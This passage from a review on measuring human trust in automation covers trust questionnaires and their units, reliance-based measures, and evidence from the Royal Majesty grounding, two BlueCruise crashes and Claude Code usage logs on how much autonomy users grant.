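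The Jian and Chancey questionnaires also seem to measure different things, so two researchers who both report "trust" may be reporting different attitudes. Among 129 students who used the same kind of aid in four experiments, scores on the two scales were only weakly related, mainly because the Jian scale's distrust items did not predict any part of the Chancey scale.

Holthausen and colleagues (2020) developed the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, in which people rate the automation in a particular driving situation. A driver can give different answers after a dry stretch of road and a wet one, so the scale is better suited to measuring resolution than the other scales.

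| Scale | What people rate | Resolution | Functional specificity | Temporal specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, 12 items | The system as a whole | If repeated at several levels of capability | Only if reworded for each function | Too long to repeat often |
| Three-item version | The system as a whole | If repeated at several levels of capability | Only if reworded for each function | If repeated as capability changes |
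| Chancey | The system's performance, process and purpose | If repeated at several levels of capability | Only if reworded for each function | If repeated as capability changes, though it is also long |
| Situational Trust Scale | The automation in one driving situation | If repeated in situations that differ in difficulty | Only if reworded for each function | If repeated as the situation changes |

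A researcher can make a trust questionnaire ask about a single function just by replacing "the system" with "the lane-keeping", but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity. For example, people may find it odd to rate the integrity of a lane-keeping function. A researcher who wants to measure functional specificity therefore has to test the new wording or accept some doubt about what the questionnaire measures.

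### What 5 out of 7 means

None of these scales has the same units as an aid's success rate. Suppose a person rates her trust at 5 out of 7 in an aid that is right 75% of the time. If 1 means 0%, 7 means 100% and the steps between them are equal, her rating corresponds to 67% and she undertrusts the aid by 8 percentage points. But if each case has only two possible answers, she may use 1 to mean 50%, the success rate of random guessing. Her 5 then corresponds to 83%, and she overtrusts the aid by 8 percentage points.

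Treating trust ratings as interval data assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in trust. If the numbers show only the order of people's trust, the scale is ordinal. Wei and colleagues (2020) treated the level of measurement of trust ratings as something to test rather than assume. Until a scale has passed such a test, the cautious choice is to treat its ratings as ordinal.

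If the steps on a trust scale are unequal, even a simple comparison of averages can mislead. Suppose two people in one group rate their trust at 2 and 7, and two people in another group both rate theirs at 4. The first group has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if a 2 stands for 20% trust, a 4 for 70% and a 7 for 75%, the first group's average trust is 47.5% and the second group's is 70%. This conversion keeps the ratings in order but reverses the order of the averages. The order of two averages is sure to hold under every such conversion only if, at every cut-off, the share of ratings above it is at least as large in the group with the higher average.

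An interval scale would solve this problem but would not reveal overtrust. It could show that one rise in trust was twice as large as another, but not whether a person trusts the aid more than its reliability warrants. The next table shows which conclusions each kind of rating can support, assuming that a person who answers in percentages means the aid's chance of being right.

| Conclusion about one person | Ordinal ratings | Interval ratings | Percentages |
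|---|---|---|---|
| Her trust fell when the aid got worse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her trust fell four times as much in the faulty aid as in the sound one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her trust slope is 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| She overtrusts the aid | No | No | Yes |

The order of a person's ratings is enough to calculate the AUC and to identify someone who trusts an aid most where it is worst. Mean bias, mean absolute error, the Brier score and the slope can be calculated only from percentage ratings, although an interval scale can show whether one condition produces a steeper slope than another for the same person.

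Trust ratings can reveal poor calibration even when they don't share units with measures of capability, if people trust equally capable aids differently. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged an aid to be less reliable if its reliability had fallen from 100% to 80% than if it had been 80% throughout. If both groups were judging the aid's current reliability, at least one was wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

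### Three ways to get common units

The simplest remedy is to ask people how many of the next 100 cases they expect the aid to get right. The answer has the same units as a success rate, so a researcher can calculate bias and slope directly. But it measures a belief about performance, which is only one basis for trust. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which people saw systems that make ethical decisions as more capable but less moral. Someone with that opinion could give a well-calibrated estimate of the system's success rate and still not want it to make the decisions.

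Other researchers use reliance as a stand-in for trust. Jensen and colleagues (2020) asked people to look for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or leave to an aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images a person should leave to an aid of a given reliability. In one condition, for example, leaving 18 images to the aid might count as overtrust and leaving 10 as undertrust.

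The units now match, but the ideal depends on the rewards as well as the aid. If the researchers paid more for speed, the ideal number of images to leave to the aid would rise, and a person who had left slightly too many might now be leaving too few. Her classification would change from overtrust to undertrust even though her opinion of the aid had stayed the same. She might also rely on the aid just to save effort, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out. They add that this method suits aids whose advice people can accept or reject. In a self-driving car, researchers can observe little more than when people take over.

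A bet could keep the common units without mixing in the person's own skill. Suppose a screener must choose between winning £10 if the aid is right about the next bag and winning £10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The urn holds 70 red balls and 30 white ones. If she bets on the aid, she thinks it has more than a 70% chance of being right. A researcher can vary the number of red balls to find the point at which she switches. Economists use choices like this to measure beliefs.

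The method only requires her to choose between two options, but it gives a result in percentages. Her workload and self-confidence should not affect the result, because she does not inspect the bag with either bet. If she switches at 85 red balls for clear bags and 75 for cluttered ones, the researcher has measured her resolution without observing any reliance. However, a series of bets interrupts the task, and a bet, like an estimate, measures only trust in performance.

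### How researchers measure appropriate trust

In a 2023 review of 96 papers, Wischnewski and colleagues found that 16 used the Jian scale and 18 compared behaviour with ideal reliance. The most common method was to compare trust between systems of high and low reliability, but they give no total for it. In the 16 papers that used the Jian scale, its scores alone could not have revealed overtrust.

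They advise researchers to avoid such relative comparisons and consider correlations between trust and capability better. But adding two points to every trust rating would leave the correlation unchanged, so researchers cannot use it to diagnose overtrust either.

Their sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because they excluded papers that made no attempt to relate trust to capability, such as those that compared trust in a system with and without explanations but had no information on how good the system was. They found many papers of this kind in health care, where researchers tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. Only two papers from medicine met their criteria.

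Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. About 40% compared an aid's capabilities with what people reported about their trust, 26% used behaviour and 20% used both. The remaining 14% presented theories or frameworks without measuring anyone's trust. (These percentages imply about 56 papers with a measure, but the review elsewhere counts 46 user studies, so they are best read as rough proportions.)

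Neither review counts how many researchers measured resolution or functional specificity. Mehrotra and colleagues mention resolution in their history of the field but do not include it in their long table of definitions, which covers calibrated, warranted, justified, responsible and several other kinds of trust. Its absence from the table does not mean that nobody measured it. For example, Mehrotra and colleagues count Zhang and colleagues' experiment with confidence scores as a measure of appropriate trust, although the experiment also bears on resolution.

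In 47 of the 96 papers in the other review, each person went through more than one condition. This is the review's best clue to how many papers measured individual resolution, but in many of the 47 the conditions differed in time or in the help people received, not in the aid's capability. The number could therefore be well below 47. It can't be calculated from the published totals, partly because some experiments that compared groups may also have given everyone both easy and hard cases.

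On functional specificity, Wischnewski and colleagues describe two papers that test whether a fault in one subsystem affects trust in others or in the whole system. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw found that one unreliable component lowered trust in reliable ones. Holländer and colleagues (2019) found that people generally trusted a subsystem more than the whole system, and that the subsystem's failure lowered their trust in the whole. The reviewers searched for terms such as "trust calibration" and "overtrust", so they may have missed researchers who wrote about system-wide trust instead. Finding two papers in 96 is therefore a sign that people who study calibration seldom look at separate functions, but it is not an estimate of how much work on the subject exists.

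Temporal specificity gets slightly more attention. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 63% of studies measured trust more than once and about a third only once. Measuring temporal specificity requires repeated ratings, but they are not enough if the aid's capability never changes. In that case, they can show how people form an opinion of the aid but not whether they would notice a change.

### When appropriate trust is just accuracy

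*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* criticises the common practice among researchers of setting out to measure trust but recording only reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues also describe a confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance. They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about an AI's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, so appropriateness is a property of beliefs. But the most common behavioural measure in their sample counts the cases in which people agree with the AI when it is right or disagree when it is wrong.

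With yes-or-no questions, this total is the person's accuracy, because anyone who agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one is right. One paper in the review notes this in its definition of appropriate trust. An expert who is right 95% of the time and never looks at the AI's advice would score 95% for appropriate trust, although her answers contain no information about what she thinks of the AI. A novice who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time would score 80%, whether he had studied its record or was in a hurry.

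Trust ratings can predict people's intentions to use a system, but that doesn't show they predict reliance well enough to stand in for it. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, a model that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor in the final analysis. But people had only read about the system, and they stated their intentions straight after rating their trust, by agreeing with similar statements. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions can differ from behaviour, and Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study that measured both reliance and trust ratings and found that the two diverged.

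Reliance can be good evidence of trust in a well-designed experiment, such as Zhang and colleagues' comparison of people who saw a confidence score with people who didn't. When both groups have the same cases, rewards and workload, and one relies on the aid more selectively, a difference in trust is the most natural explanation. Reliance also matters in its own right, because overtrust in an aid does harm only when somebody acts on the aid's mistakes.

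This reply justifies using reliance to study what changes trust, but not calling a level of reliance overtrust, because effort, rewards and self-confidence affect that level in both groups. It also doesn't justify the agreement score, which cannot distinguish an expert who ignores the AI from one who uses it well. Researchers who record only reliance can avoid the problem by calling it reliance. Those who want to make claims about trust also need to ask people about it, ideally before showing them the aid's answer.

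## Evidence from accidents and everyday use

Most laboratory experiments last an hour or so and use aids that fail often, because researchers need failures to study. In everyday life, people may use a system for years before it fails in a way that matters, and that failure can kill people. Accident reports and usage logs record what people do in these circumstances. They rarely include trust ratings, so investigators have to infer trust from behaviour.

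### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty, one of Lee and See's examples of misuse, ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

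The ship left Bermuda for Boston at 12:03 on 9 June. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver, which was normally accurate to within 100 metres. The receiver first lost its satellite signal at 12:52 because the antenna cable had come loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed since the last known position. As a result, the autopilot could no longer correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest.

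When the ship ran aground at 22:25 the next day, it was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) off its intended track, having drifted an average of only half a nautical mile per hour. The NTSB says the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours, which matches the time since departure. But the NTSB's own timings put the first loss of signal about 33½ hours before the grounding. Lee and See's figure of 24 hours is too low in either case.

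The receiver did signal the change with a one-second chirp and the letters SOL and DR, which meant it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the letters were small, the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and nobody had connected it to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its track.

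### Checks that shared a source

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the map. They all testified that they had not seen SOL or DR, although they were reading numbers from the screen that displayed those letters.

The autopilot sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both made essentially the same calculation from the same heading and speed data, so the alarm stayed silent. The chart, the map and the silent alarm all depended on the same faulty estimate, although they looked like three separate reasons to trust the position.

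The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, an older navigation system that uses radio stations on land. The receiver was independent of the GPS and apparently working, but the second officer treated it as a backup and did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to believe, because by 19:20 the ship was probably passing a buoy 15 miles from the one he expected to see. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

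That buoy appeared on the radar at about the time and place where the chief officer expected the correct buoy, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. He told the captain he had seen it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action.

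### Trust that carried over to another mode

Lee and See include modes among the things people can trust. The officers had come to trust the receiver when it was using satellites, and they kept relying on it in a mode that didn't warrant the same trust. This looks like low functional specificity. It also looks like low temporal specificity, because the receiver's capability fell soon after departure but the officers' reliance never changed.

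But the officers testified that they understood SOL and DR, and they had often dealt with brief GPS interruptions, which they called chopping. When the map jumped about and the position alarm sounded, as it usually did, they switched the autopilot to a mode that steered a selected course until the GPS recovered. They might have given a sensible answer if asked how far they would trust dead reckoning after a day at sea, but on this voyage they didn't realise that the mode had changed. A clearer display would have helped with that more than a lesson about dead reckoning, although the NTSB also thought that the crew knew too little about this mode.

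The officers may also have learned from chopping to ignore the letters and wait for the alarm. The interruptions generally lasted a few minutes. At the average drift on this voyage, five minutes of dead reckoning would add only about 80 metres of error. Even an officer who had watched the mode closely during these interruptions would have learned little about how it performed over a day and a half.

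The NTSB says only that the officers "may have believed" that years of reliable service made a second source unnecessary. This explanation fits the chief officer, who had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship's bridge. The second officer had joined less than six weeks before the accident, so he could not have built up years of trust in this receiver. He may have adopted his colleagues' opinion of it, or copied their routine without forming one.

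### A car that doesn't slow down for stopped vehicles

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford cars using BlueCruise. The system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and it allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. In San Antonio, Texas, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph at night, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked.

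Ford allowed hands-free driving on that road, but the situation was beyond the system's capability. Above 65 mph, the cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking, because at long range the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car. The car's separate emergency braking system can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this system to react in such conditions.

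The driver therefore needed very specific trust. He could expect the cruise control to slow down for moving traffic at 75 mph, and often for a stopped car at 60 mph, but not for a stopped car at 75 mph. The speed limit was 70 mph, so he could legally exceed the 65 mph threshold. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the threshold.

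Experience was unlikely to teach him about it either. He had bought the car new, and it had covered almost 12,000 miles, but stopped cars in the middle of a fast highway are rare. If he had seen the car stop for stationary vehicles at lower speeds, that would have wrongly suggested that he could rely on it to do the same at highway speed. The hands-free mode may also mislead drivers. It requires a mapped road and visible lane markings, which help the car steer, but a driver could take permission to let go of the wheel as a sign that the car can also deal with obstacles there.

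### Inferring overtrust from a crash

The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver was distracted and relied too much on the automation. In the last five seconds, he looked mainly at the car's centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. No glance at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. The car had warned him twice in the previous half-minute to look ahead, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds.

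This is strong evidence of distraction but weaker evidence of overtrust. The driver declined an NTSB interview, though he told Ford that he was definitely paying attention. He may have believed that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle. He may have known that it might not, but thought he was unlikely to meet one. Or he may have been so absorbed in the directions that he wasn't thinking about the automation, in which case he might have looked away just as often in an ordinary car. Records of his glances when driving without automation would help test this last explanation.

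He may also have trusted the system that monitored his attention. It warns a driver who looks away for five continuous seconds, but even a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. During the last five seconds it classified him as attentive and gave no warning. A driver could take the lack of a warning as evidence that he was watching the road well enough.

The other crash, in Philadelphia, is even weaker evidence about trust. The driver was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. She appeared to be holding a phone. Two people died. The NTSB again cited overreliance, but it could not establish how familiar she was with BlueCruise. Someone who drives drunk at that speed might take similar risks without automation.

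Accident investigators also see an unusual selection of trips. Suppose that drivers are inattentive on 5% of trips and are 20 times as likely to crash on those trips. About half of all crashes will then involve an inattentive driver. Many people who overtrust their cars never crash, because they never meet a situation the car can't handle.

Even the record of crashes is incomplete. Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to the US regulator between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned about the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. Crash databases do not show how often drivers noticed a problem and took over in time.

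Researchers could ask owners about their beliefs directly in a survey, including owners who have never crashed. To measure functional specificity, they would have to name both the function and the conditions. For example, they could ask whether the cruise control would slow down for a stopped car at 50 mph and at 75 mph. An owner who answered yes to both would have missed the distinction that mattered in San Antonio.

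### How much autonomy people give a coding agent

Usage logs include uneventful sessions as well as failures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, in which the AI model Claude carries out programming tasks, and with other agents that use Anthropic's models.

According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic interprets the increase as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may just have adjusted the settings to their preferences as they got to know the tool.

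The increase in automatic approval could also reflect who kept using the tool. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If people who began with automatic approval were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, their share of users would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their settings. Following the same people over time would separate these explanations.

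Blockchain News reports that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned where it tends to go wrong, which would be a sign of better resolution. But the difference could also come from greater use of automatic approval, because people who approve each action themselves can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. An increase in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would then raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody got better at spotting mistakes.

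These overall rates can't show whether people give Claude more autonomy on the tasks it does well. An analyst would need to compare the autonomy people allow on each kind of task with Claude's success rate on it, and consider how serious a mistake would be. A programmer might approve everything in a hobby project but check every action in a bank's payment system, even if she thought Claude equally reliable in both.

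Approval rates also don't measure how well users distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. But most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate may be correct. If 30 requests in 1,000 were harmful, a careful user who refused exactly those 30 would have the same 97% approval rate as a careless user who refused 30 at random, though the careless user would stop only about one of the harmful requests.

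Later logs may be even harder to interpret because Anthropic has since made auto mode, an alternative to manual review, the default on several plans. A user who keeps the default may trust Claude or may never have looked at the settings. Another Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the analysis gives a broad picture of use but little opportunity to see how one person's choices change.

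Anthropic or another provider could collect the missing trust ratings by occasionally asking users, before a task starts, how likely the agent is to complete it correctly.
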